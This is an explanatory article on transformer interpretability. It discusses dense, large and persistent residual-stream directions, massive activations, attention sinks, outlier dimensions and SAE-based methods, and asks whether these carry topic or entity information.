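# Large and dense directions in the transformer residual stream, and what they carry about entities and topics

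## What do "large", "dense" and "persistent" mean for a direction in the residual stream?

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. As it runs, it keeps a long list of numbers for each piece, and its layers revise these lists in turn until the last layer produces a prediction. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks compute, treat each list as a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. They look for directions in that space that represent something, such as a language, a part of speech, or a person being discussed.

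Most of the directions researchers find in the residual stream are active on very few words. Others are dense (active on a large share of all text), large (much greater in magnitude than the directions around them), or persistent (raised for sentences at a time). These directions might represent a text's current topic, since the topic of a paragraph bears on nearly every word in it. Whether they do is an open question, partly because a direction can have any one of these properties without the others.

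### The residual stream

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix maps each token to a starting vector of $d$ numbers. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) studies Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and a $d$ of 4096. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of both.

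Information passes between tokens only in the attention block, which consists of several heads. For the token at position $i$, a head computes a weight $a_{i,j}$ for every position $j$ up to and including $i$. The weights add up to one and depend on how well the vectors at the two positions match under a learned comparison. The head multiplies each vector $x_j$ by a learned matrix $W_{OV}$ and outputs the weighted sum $\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_{OV}$. The feed-forward block processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix.

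Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it. In the notation of Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, layer $l$ computes

$$\hat{h}_l = h_l + \mathrm{Attention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)), \qquad h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat{h}_l)).$$

The residual stream is the running vector $h_l$. After the last layer, it equals the token's embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks, so whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer adds its negative. The model turns the final sum into a score for every entry in the vocabulary.

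That holds across layers within one token, but not from one token to the next. The vector for the eighth token starts as that token's embedding, with nothing in it from the seventh. If a signal stays high over twenty tokens, then at each token either attention has copied it or the layers have computed it again.

The "Norm" in the equations is a rescaling of the vector before a block receives it. Older models use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the $d$ numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Many current ones, Llama among them, use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction:

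$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2}} \odot \gamma.$$

Here $\gamma$ is a learned vector of gains, one per coordinate, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The denominator is the vector's length, $\lVert x \rVert$, divided by $\sqrt{d}$. Implementations add a tiny constant under the root to avoid division by zero. Doubling every number in $x$ leaves the output the same, so a block receives the proportions of the residual vector but not its overall size.

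### Features as directions

A direction is a vector $u$ of length one in the space of the residual stream. The projection of a residual vector $x$ on $u$ is the dot product $p = u \cdot x$, which measures how far $x$ extends along $u$. For example, the vector $(3, 4)$ has a projection of 3 on $(1, 0)$ and 5 on $(0.6, 0.8)$, which points the same way as $(3, 4)$.

Interpretability research relies on the hypothesis that models represent features, meaning properties of the text, along directions in the residual stream. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), an informal collection of research notes, Chris Olah separates two claims that earlier writing had combined, that each feature is one-dimensional and that features behave linearly. Linearity means that the model represents two features together by adding their vectors, and a stronger presence of a feature by a longer vector. Olah regards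 linearity as the deeper claim and expects that some features need several dimensions. For example, if the vector for "midnight on Tuesday" lies between those for Tuesday and Wednesday, the feature is better described as a curve through all the days, and any single direction picks out one point on it. The same could be true of topics and entities, so a single direction may be too simple to represent a topic.

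There also seem to be far more features than dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more if they may overlap slightly. Two random directions in 4096 dimensions have a dot product of typical size $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.016. As long as only a few features are present on any one token, such overlaps add little noise, so a model can pack many features into the same space, an arrangement called superposition. Nobody has counted all the features in a model. The notes from Anthropic mention 13 million found in one version of its model Claude, including features for some neighbourhoods of San Francisco. Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops in that city. Olah estimates that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks, and extrapolates that there are at least a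 hundred times more features than were found.

Those 13 million came from a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network that takes a residual vector apart. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, write its two steps as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\, x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

The encoder has one row for each latent, or unit, of the SAE. It takes the dot product of each row with $x$, adds a bias, and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets negative or small results to zero. This gives $f(x)$, a long list of activations, most of them zero and none negative. The decoder has one column for each latent. It multiplies each column by the matching activation, then adds the results and a bias to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training reduces the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ while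 keeping the number of active latents low, through either a penalty or a fixed limit. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) trained SAEs with 16,384 latents and a limit of 20 active latents per token on average, so the average latent is active on about 0.12% of tokens.

Researchers usually take a latent's direction to be its decoder column, scaled to length one. We write $d_j$ for this unit vector and $p_j(t) = d_j \cdot x_t$ for the projection of $x_t$ onto it at token $t$. The projection differs from the activation $f_j(x_t)$, which comes from the encoder and has a cut-off. The projection has no cut-off, and it also includes the contribution of anything else in $x_t$ that overlaps with $d_j$.

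### Density, magnitude and persistence

The density of a latent is the share of tokens on which it is active. Over a corpus of $N$ tokens,

$$D_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f_j(x_t) > 0\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Sun and colleagues call a latent dense if $D_j$ exceeds 0.1. Next to the average latent in an SAE like the one just described, that is a factor of about eighty.

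Strictly speaking, density is a property of an SAE latent on a given corpus, not of a direction. A projection onto a direction is almost never exactly zero, so what counts as "active" depends on the SAE's cut-off. When Sun and colleagues tested whether some latents follow a token's position in its sentence, they used projections instead of the cut-off. Latent activations can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents, called an antipodal pair, to cover both ways along a line. If one fires on 30% of tokens and the other on a different 40%, the line is in use on 70%, which neither latent's density shows. Fernando and Guitchounts use "dense" in another sense. When they report that activations grow dense over the layers, they mean that more of the 4096 coordinates take sizeable values. This doesn't measure the share of tokens on which a latent is active.

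Magnitude is the size of what a direction contributes at a given token, either as an absolute projection or as a share of the squared length of the vector:

$$M_j(t) = |p_j(t)|, \qquad S_j(t) = \frac{p_j(t)^2}{\lVert x_t \rVert^2}.$$

The share uses squares so that the shares of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to one. It also tracks the size of the direction's component in the next block's input. With all gains at 1, RMSNorm turns a projection $p_j$ into $\sqrt{d}\, p_j / \lVert x \rVert$, and the square of that is $d \cdot S_j$. The share doesn't show whether the block uses this input. Both measures give one number per token, so calling a direction large requires a summary over tokens, and the peak can be very different from the median.

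For persistence, Luo and colleagues supply a formula. They take the tokens on which latent $j$ is active and look at the projection $\tau$ tokens later:

$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[p_j(t+\tau) \mid f_j(x_t) > 0\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[p_j(t)\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[p_j(t) \mid f_j(x_t) > 0\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[p_j(t)\right]}.$$

The term subtracted in the numerator and denominator is the average projection over all tokens. A value of 1 means that the full rise in the projection remains after $\tau$ tokens, and 0 means that the projection has returned to its average. The latent need not fire in between, so the measure also detects a signal that persists below the latent's threshold.

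The standard formula for persistence works badly for very dense latents, which makes it a weak test of whether dense directions are also persistent. Its denominator equals $(1 - D_j)$ times the gap between the average projection on active tokens and the average on inactive ones. As density approaches 1, the denominator shrinks towards zero, and small errors in the averages can change the result a lot. A direction with the same projection on every token has no persistence in this sense, because its projection never rises.

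### An example with ten tokens

This example uses the text "Old ships carried salt from Venice to towns along rivers", with one token per word, and three invented, mutually perpendicular directions. The projection onto the first-token direction is 100 at "Old" and 0 elsewhere. The projection onto the noun direction is 4 at "ships", "salt", "Venice", "towns" and "rivers", and 0 elsewhere. The projection onto the trade direction is 1 at all eight tokens from "carried" to "rivers", and 0 at the first two. The rest of each residual vector has a squared length of 83, and each direction has a latent that is active wherever the projection onto it is above zero.

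| | First-token direction | Noun direction | Trade direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| Largest projection | 100 | 4 | 1 |
| Largest share of squared length | 99% | 16% | 1% |
| Persistence at a lag of one token | −0.11 | −1 | 1 |

The noun direction averages 2 over the text, is 4 when active, and is 0 one token later, so its persistence is $(0-2)/(4-2) = -1$. The first-token direction averages 10, so its persistence is $(0-10)/(100-10)$, or about −0.11. The trade direction averages 0.8 and is still 1 one token after each activation whenever the text has a next token, so its persistence is $(1-0.8)/(1-0.8) = 1$.

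The trade direction is the densest, followed by the noun direction and then the first-token direction. The order by magnitude is the reverse, with the first-token direction largest and the trade direction smallest. The trade direction is also the most persistent. The first-token direction ranks second and the noun direction third, but the difference between them matters little because both signals are gone by the next word.

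The trade direction is the densest as well as the most persistent only because the whole corpus is one sentence about trade. If we add 99 more ten-token texts on other subjects, with the same pattern for first tokens and nouns but no trade, the noun direction still has a density of 50% and the first-token direction 10%, but the trade direction drops to 8 tokens in 1,000, or 0.8%. Its persistence, counted within each text, is still 1. The densest direction is then the one for nouns, the largest is the one for first tokens, and the most persistent is the one for trade, which a search for dense latents would miss. A direction for a single topic or person should likewise be persistent but not dense in any broad corpus. If a dense direction carries topics, it would have to do so differently, for instance by standing for different topics in different texts.

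In the example sentence, every noun but the last has another noun two words after it, so the noun direction scores −1 at a lag of one token and 1 at a lag of two. Judging persistence therefore requires the whole curve across lags. Similarly, the ranking of directions by magnitude depends on the summary statistic. The median projection over the ten tokens is 2 for the noun direction, 1 for the trade direction and 0 for the first-token direction, so the "largest" direction ranks last by median. The first-token direction is an exaggerated, simplified example of what the literature calls massive activations, which are values in a few coordinates at a few tokens that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

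Real directions aren't at right angles either. With a typical overlap of 0.016, a component of length 100 raises or lowers the projection on an unrelated direction by about 1.6. The projection on the trade direction could then be larger for the token "Old" than for any word related to trade.

### Norms grow with depth

The numbers in the example all come from one layer, and the scale changes from layer to layer. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, ran dozens of prompts through GPT2-XL and plotted the length, or norm, of the residual vectors at each layer. The norm rose by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, which compounds to a factor of 4.9. Most of the other models they tried also had long stretches of exponential growth. In the smallest, the norm grew faster than exponentially. In some models from the research group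 EleutherAI, it fell over some of the layers, which surprised Heimersheim and Turner.

Some growth follows from addition alone. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) describes the simplest case, in which $L$ layers each add an independent random vector of length one. The expected squared length of the sum is then $L$, so the norm grows like $\sqrt{L}$, which would give a factor of 2.9 over layers 5 to 41. The actual growth is steeper. Heimersheim and Turner confirmed that it is well above what the block outputs would produce if they were uncorrelated with the stream, so the outputs must point partly in the stream's existing direction. Csordás and colleagues saw something similar in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, where the layers' outputs have a positive cosine similarity with the stream.

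It is less clear why training produces this growth. Heimersheim and Turner found that it comes at least partly from the weights. When they fed random vectors of a fixed size to the feed-forward blocks of layers 30 to 43, the outputs still grew at the observed rate. Their favoured explanation, which they offered as a guess, is that a block receives only the rescaled vector, which makes it hard to compute how much to subtract to erase something. The block can instead add new material at a slightly larger size, so that the old material makes up a smaller share of the rescaled vector.

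The placement of normalisation strongly affects how fast the hidden state grows with depth. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, trained models of up to 3.2 billion parameters and found that the variance of the hidden state grows exponentially with depth when the model normalises only the input of each block, and roughly linearly when it also normalises the output. Google's Gemma 2 normalises both. Consistent with this, Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, measured growth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers they analysed, but only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B.

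"Exponential" only loosely describes the norm's growth. Dhor and Chen also give a growth factor per layer, 1.326 for Qwen3-8B-Base, and if that held at each of the model's 36 layers, the norm would rise more than 20,000-fold. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) found in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* that the first and last layers of Pythia-410m, an EleutherAI model, change the norm a lot and the middle layers hardly at all.

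A projection means little without the layer it comes from. If a direction has a projection of 10 where the residual stream's norm is 50, its share of the squared length is 4%. If the norm then grows by a factor of 4.9, as it does in GPT2-XL, while the projection stays at 10, the share falls to 0.17%, even though nothing has removed the signal. In Gemma-2-2B, where Sun and colleagues studied dense latents, growth by a factor of 1.5 would still cut the share by more than half.

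Comparisons within a single layer are more reliable. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports tightly concentrated norms in seven models, with 40 prompts for each, so residual vectors differ mainly in direction rather than length. A ranking by absolute projection should therefore nearly match a ranking by share. This may not hold at the beginning-of-sequence token, where Heimersheim and Turner found that the norm follows a different, irregular curve.

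## Do the very largest activations carry topic or entity information?

The very largest activations in a language model's residual stream almost certainly don't carry topic or entity information. They occur on a handful of tokens, usually including the first, and barely change from one text to the next. Models break down without them, but they seem to act as constants. Several other kinds of large value have similar names, and some of those vary with the text.

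### A few enormous, nearly constant values

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named the phenomenon in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. (They are a different group from the Sun and colleagues who studied dense latents.) They ran a range of models on 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens each and examined single coordinates of the residual vectors. They call a value massive if its absolute size is over 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median at that layer.

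In one middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. The model has at most four massive activations in a text, always in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly in layer 2 of 32 and stay nearly constant until layer 30, which probably explains the irregular norms that Heimersheim and Turner saw at the beginning of a sequence. LLaMA2-13B has massive activations only at the first token, while Mistral-7B, Phi-2 and LLaMA2-70B also have them at other punctuation marks and at words such as "and" and "of".

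Massive activations are therefore extremely large but not dense, since two tokens make up only 0.05% of a 4,096-token sequence. They also aren't persistent in the sense used here, because they last across layers but not across tokens.

Across the 100 sequences, the largest value in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. In LLaMA2-13B the figures were −1,278 and 15. To test whether this variation mattered, Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced the massive activations at the layer where they first appear, either with zero or with their average over many texts, then ran the rest of the model as normal. The table gives the perplexity on WikiText, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and the average accuracy on five question-answering benchmarks.

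| | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to the average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing an equal number of median-sized values did no harm. So the models depend on these few large values, but work with any values close to the average. If later layers used these values to identify what the text was about, replacing them with an average over unrelated texts should have hurt performance.

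A second reason, at least for the first token, is that each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token's vector can't contain anything about the words that follow. The first full stop could in principle hold a summary of the first sentence, but replacing the values there with their averages in LLaMA2-7B didn't hurt performance either.

Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that models store constants at these tokens because the first token is available to every later one, and because punctuation carries little meaning that could be lost. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

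### One layer creates them

The 2024 work did not settle how the values arise. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces them to a single layer in each model examined. In Qwen3-4B this is layer 7. Before that layer, the first token's vector is about as long as any other. In layer 7, the normalisation before the feed-forward block boosts the first token much more than the rest, because its vector has large values in coordinates where the learned gains are large. The feed-forward block then amplifies it further, making its activations several hundred times larger than in the previous layer. Later layers only pass the result along in the residual sum.

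In Qwen3-4B, the first token's vector after layer 7 points in nearly the same direction for inputs from quite different tasks. The model doesn't put a special start token before the text, so the network is turning different first words into almost the same vector rather than starting from a shared embedding.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found a similar pattern in Llama and Qwen models, although in some of them two early blocks together produce the massive activations. The middle blocks add values roughly 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the affected coordinates. One or more late blocks then add values about as large as the early ones but opposite in sign, which cancels the massive activations before the model makes its prediction.

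The feed-forward block in these models has three matrices rather than two:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(h) = W_{\mathrm{down}}\left(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\mathrm{gate}}h) \odot (W_{\mathrm{up}}h)\right).$$

SiLU is a smooth function that returns large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. Where it leaves its input unchanged, the block multiplies two linear functions of $h$ together, so its output grows with the square of the input. In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that a single direction $s$ dominates this product in the affected coordinates. The output in coordinate $k$ is then approximately

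$$\lambda_k\,(s \cdot h)^2,$$

where $\lambda_k$ is a large number fixed by the weights. The affected coordinates share nearly the same $s$, which is why they become massive together and in almost fixed ratios.

The first token triggers this because it has no other token to attend to. Attention at that position is therefore the same linear map in every text, and this map turns the vector towards $s$. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed each vocabulary entry at the first position in turn, over 98% produced massive activations in every model. The exceptions were mostly rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed during training. Full stops and line breaks are in a similar situation because they attend mainly to themselves in the early layers.

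Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute part of this account. They found that the assumption that SiLU leaves its input unchanged was approximately true in only one of the six models they checked. They attribute the effect to one coordinate of the block's input. When they fed LLaMA-3.2-1B sequences of five random tokens, the first token in the example they show had a value of 8.8 at coordinate 894 and values below 2 in absolute size at all other coordinates. They also fed random vectors directly into the block. These produced massive activations when the largest value was moved to coordinate 894, but not when it was moved to coordinate 0 or 1742.

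They also derive what happens as the value $x$ in that coordinate grows. The output approaches

$$x^2 \sum_j \alpha_j\, \omega_j,$$

where $\omega_j$ is the $j$-th column of $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ scaled to length one, and the $\alpha_j$ depend only on the weights. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, one column has 99.98% of the total squared weight, so the output has the shape of that column whatever the other coordinates contain.

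The output is quadratic in both accounts, and its pattern comes from the weights. The accounts' disagreement over SiLU matters little to whether the largest activations carry topic or entity information. Random tokens and even random vectors trigger the mechanism, so it can't depend on the text having a topic.

### From massive activations to attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention in many heads regardless of its meaning. In language models, sinks and massive activations tend to occur at the same tokens. The usual link between them runs through normalisation:

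1. RMSNorm rescales the vector before each attention block. With the average values for LLaMA2-7B's first token, 2,557 and −1,507, it divides every coordinate by about 46. If we ignore the learned gains, the two massive coordinates come out at about 55 and −32, while a coordinate of median size, 0.2, comes out at 0.004. In an ordinary token, a typical coordinate comes out near 1. Little is left of the first token except the two constants.
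2. Each head multiplies the normalised vector by a matrix to get a key, the vector that later tokens are compared with. Nearly constant inputs give nearly constant keys.
3. The head compares the current token's own vector, its query, with every key up to that point. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens match the constant key better than the others. The weights have to add up to one, so the sink takes most of them.
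4. The vector that the sink contributes to the head's output is nearly the same in every text.

Sun, Chen and colleagues illustrated the last step with the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." The contributions from "Summer" and the first full stop were almost identical at every token, so the head in effect adds a constant to its output. A head that puts most of its weight on a sink brings in very little from the rest of the text.

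Normalisation also helps explain why the small variation in massive activations doesn't matter. In LLaMA2-7B, the standard deviation is about 5.5% of the mean for both large coordinates. If they rise and fall together, as the fixed ratios imply, dividing by the vector's length removes nearly all of that variation before any block receives it.

The weight a token places on the sink varies with the text, but it depends on that token's query, so any information in the weight comes from the attending token. To test the idea that sinks work as a switch, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch. In the standard model, the sink ratio, which measures how common sinks are, was 46.0% and the largest activation was 3,818. When they added an explicit switch for each channel of the attention output, computed from the current token's representation, the ratio fell to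 4.5% and the largest activation to 202, while perplexity hardly changed.

Sinks don't require massive activations, either. Normalising the output of each block as well as its input cut the largest activation to 520 and left the sink ratio at 44.7%. In another run, which computed the training loss only on positions after the first 1,024 tokens, the sink ratio fell to 13.0% while the largest activation rose tenfold, to 38,470. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads restrict attention to nearby text, and that massive activations are a by-product of where the architecture normalises. Their results fit the first conclusion well, but the second is harder to settle, because a model trained without massive activations may have learned another way to perform the same function.

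### A protected output channel

*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) addresses that dispute by considering whether massive activations exist only because the residual stream serves both as a workspace for the layers and as the source of the final prediction. If so, a separate stream for the prediction should be free of them.

Vemula trained models of 160 million and 290 million parameters with two streams. The layers can write to the first and erase from it, but they can only add to the second, by copying material from the first. By the end of training, the prediction comes from the second stream alone. An outlier still appeared in the second stream. At 290 million parameters, the strongest coordinate there was 7.0 times the median coordinate, compared with 28.3 times in a standard model. It was 3.4 times as large on the first token as on tokens in general. When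 the penalty on copying was six times stronger, the first-token ratio rose to 4.7, and the same coordinate was the largest in 96% of layers instead of 58%.

Vemula takes this as evidence that the outliers serve a function, but that seems too strong. The protected stream is filled from the workspace, which has its own outlier in the same coordinate, so the outlier may just be copied along with everything else. Less copying would also make the protected stream more similar from layer to layer. That could by itself keep one coordinate the largest for more layers, though it wouldn't explain the greater concentration on the first token. The standard 290-million-parameter model is also a poor baseline because it lacked the usual pattern. Its strongest coordinate was about as large on the first token as elsewhere (a ratio of 1.01). Vemula trained each configuration only once and acknowledges that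 the models are small. Vemula also did not measure whether the values change with the subject of a text.

### Adversarial robustness

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, propose that massive activations instead protect the model against small, deliberately harmful changes to its input. Each unit in a feed-forward block switches on or off at a boundary in the space of its inputs. If a representation is close to many of these boundaries, a small change to it can change the output greatly. One huge coordinate can move the representation far from all of them if the units' weights on that coordinate are large enough.

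They zeroed the largest activations in several trained networks and measured the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack. In a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare, zeroing the top four cut this share from 59.4% to 2.0%, while zeroing four random activations left it at 57.3%. In Pythia 160M, zeroing the top six cut it from 6.6% to 1.0%. Ordinary accuracy also fell, from 63.5% to 26.0% in the GPT model and from 41.2% to 21.1% in Pythia 160M.

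The experiment confirms that networks depend on their largest values, but it is weaker evidence that the purpose of these values is robustness, because a network that loses a constant it relies on may become erratic in many ways. The mathematical argument leaves out attention and normalisation. Since normalisation removes overall size, the step from a large value to a large distance needs more justification in a real transformer. The experiment also didn't test replacing the largest values with their averages. If a constant had protected the model just as well, that would be evidence against the values carrying content, since the constant would be making the output less sensitive to the input.

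Fahradyan and colleagues also use "massive activation" more broadly than the 2024 definition. In their Shakespeare model and the Pythia models, large values appear at every token, and they report similar patterns in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3. These values are dense as well as large. Sun, Chen and colleagues had already distinguished massive activations from "outlier features", which are coordinates with fairly large values on many tokens. They found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which had massive activations.

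### Outlier dimensions in the last layer

Coordinates that are large on most tokens could at least carry information that changes over the course of the text. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) worked out what these coordinates do in the last layer. They ran eight models on 50,000 Wikipedia passages and looked for coordinates whose typical value was among the most extreme 1% of all values in that layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 of them, out of several thousand coordinates. Most weren't outliers in earlier layers.

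Setting the 36 outlier dimensions of Pythia-12b to zero reduced its accuracy at predicting the next token from 43.0% to 34.3%, and increased the number of different tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. With only the outlier dimensions kept, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. The outlier dimensions push the prediction towards common words by default, and the model predicts a rarer word only when the other dimensions outweigh them.

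The pattern isn't universal. In OPT-13b and Gemma-9b, removing the outlier dimensions cost less than half a percentage point of accuracy, and in OPT-13b their contributions to the tokens they favour nearly cancelled out. But where the dimensions have a clear function, it concerns how common the next word is. They are both dense and large, and still don't seem to track topics. (Directions that regulate the entropy of the prediction, meaning how widely it spreads over the vocabulary, are a separate matter.)

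### Large values that do vary with the input

The best-known argument that unusually large vectors carry content comes from work on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) interpreted patch vectors with abnormally high norms as holding information about the whole image. They gave the models extra learned tokens, called registers, to hold this information instead. The models then had smoother attention maps and did better on downstream tasks. This interpretation is more plausible for image patches than for the first word of a text, because each patch can attend to all the others and so could summarise the whole image.

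Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced all the registers' features, at every layer, with averages over 10,000 images. Image classification accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in models of four sizes, so classification doesn't rely on what the registers hold about a particular image. The registers may still contain such information, and other tasks may use it. The test also doesn't cover high-norm patches in models trained without registers. In one such model, CLIP ViT-L, the researchers fixed only the two largest activations at their averages, and the loss of accuracy was again negligible.

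The two sets of findings are compatible. A vector can be long because of a couple of constant coordinates and still carry information about the image in the hundreds of others. Similarly, the smaller coordinates of a punctuation token in a language model might carry information about the preceding sentence, although normalisation would shrink them a great deal before they reached an attention head. Either way, the large coordinates contribute only a constant.

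Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Massive values in self-attention modules are the key to contextual knowledge understanding* that large values are linked to content. These values are in the queries and keys, which each head computes from the normalised residual vector, so they aren't massive activations in the residual stream. Queries and keys determine where a head attends. If disturbing these values makes a model worse at using the context, that shows the head needs them to find the right tokens, but the topic itself could be stored elsewhere.

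The most direct attempt to identify a text's subject from extreme activation values is an informal experiment posted on an online forum. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote sentences on ten subjects, each in one of twelve styles or languages, and the experimenter ran them through six Pythia and GPT-2 models with at most about a billion parameters. For each combination of subject and style, the experimenter estimated the distribution of activation values at each layer, then assigned each new sentence to the combination under which its values were most likely. One version used all the values, and another used only those in the far tails.

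Japanese sentences were easy to recognise, Spanish and capital letters were moderately easy, and subjects were much harder. Many subjects had F1 scores, which account for both false alarms and misses, between 0.2 and 0.35. Guessing among ten equally common subjects would give about 0.1. Using only the tails raised the average F1 score for subjects by 0.03 in four of the models but failed almost completely in the two smallest Pythia models.

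So fairly extreme values differ a little between subjects and a lot between some languages. But each layer has tens of these values, many more than the handful of massive activations, and a value that is the same in every text couldn't have helped to tell subjects apart. The method also ignores which coordinate a value comes from, so it can detect that the overall spread of activations shifts with the subject, but it can't identify which direction, if any, represents the subject.

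## How are dense, large and persistent directions found?

To find these directions, researchers collect residual vectors at one layer, exclude tokens with massive activations, and measure each property separately. They use principal component analysis to find directions with high variance, and they measure density by how often each SAE latent is active. One measure of persistence is the length of a latent's active runs. Researchers have studied dense latents in the most detail. Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into classes but could explain fewer than half of the latents.

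### Collecting vectors and removing outliers

Massive activations have to be removed early because they can outweigh everything else. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) took residual vectors from the middle layer of ten models, using 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text for each. They computed the first principal component, the direction along which the vectors vary most around their average. It accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the total variance.

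A few tokens can cause this because variance depends on squared distance. For example, one token in 100 might have a vector 100 times as long as the others, with all the long vectors pointing the same way. The long vectors then contribute $0.01 \times 100^2 = 100$ to the average squared length, while the other tokens contribute about 1. The first principal component points towards the long vectors and accounts for about 99% of the variance, whatever the other tokens contain.

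Dropping the first token of each text is enough for only some models. Delisle and Tan recomputed the first component's share of the variance after each exclusion, and the table gives the results. Special tokens are markers such as the one that opens a text.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
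| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |

Even for Llama, whether dropping the first position works depends on the input format. When Delisle and Tan ran Llama without its opening marker, the first component still accounted for 91% of the variance after they dropped that position.

A cutoff on the norm is more reliable. In Qwen3-8B-Base, removing the longest 0.8% of vectors reduced the first component's share from 99.7% to 2.9% at layer 7, and from 99.1% to 2.5% at layer 18. Cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm gave the same result at both layers, as expected given the size of massive activations. The choice of cutoff mattered at layer 30, where the highest removed nothing and left the share at 75%, while the two lower ones reduced it to 8%.

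The outliers also distort the SAE. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on each model from different random starting points. Each SAE reconstructed the first component by combining 38 to 106 latents that were partly aligned with it. At most 2.6% of these latents had a close match in another run, compared with roughly half of all latents, so any one of them may be an accident of a single training run. The usual quality score, the share of total variance explained, can be high despite this problem. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component.

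To fix this, they subtract each vector's projection on the first component, train the SAE on the remainder, and add the projection back to the output. In the seven affected models, this raised the match rate among the 50 latents whose removal does the most damage from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For a study of topics, dropping the outlying tokens seems better, because removing a direction from every vector also discards ordinary tokens' components along it.

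### Norms and principal components

The next step is to compute the norms of the remaining vectors and repeat the principal component analysis. Dividing a vector's squared projection on a direction by its squared norm gives that direction's share of the vector's squared length. Each component after the first is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all earlier ones. If the projections on component $i$ have variance $\lambda_i$, its share of the total variance is $\lambda_i / \sum_k \lambda_k$.

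This share depends on both density and magnitude. A projection of 10 on 1% of tokens and 0 elsewhere has a variance of 0.99. A projection of 1 on half the tokens and −1 on the other half has a variance of 1. Principal component analysis ranks these two directions about equally, although the first is sparse and large and the second is dense and small. It also subtracts the average vector first, so it misses a direction with the same large projection on every token. An SAE has a bias that can supply such a constant, and Sun and colleagues found a group of dense latents closely aligned with that bias.

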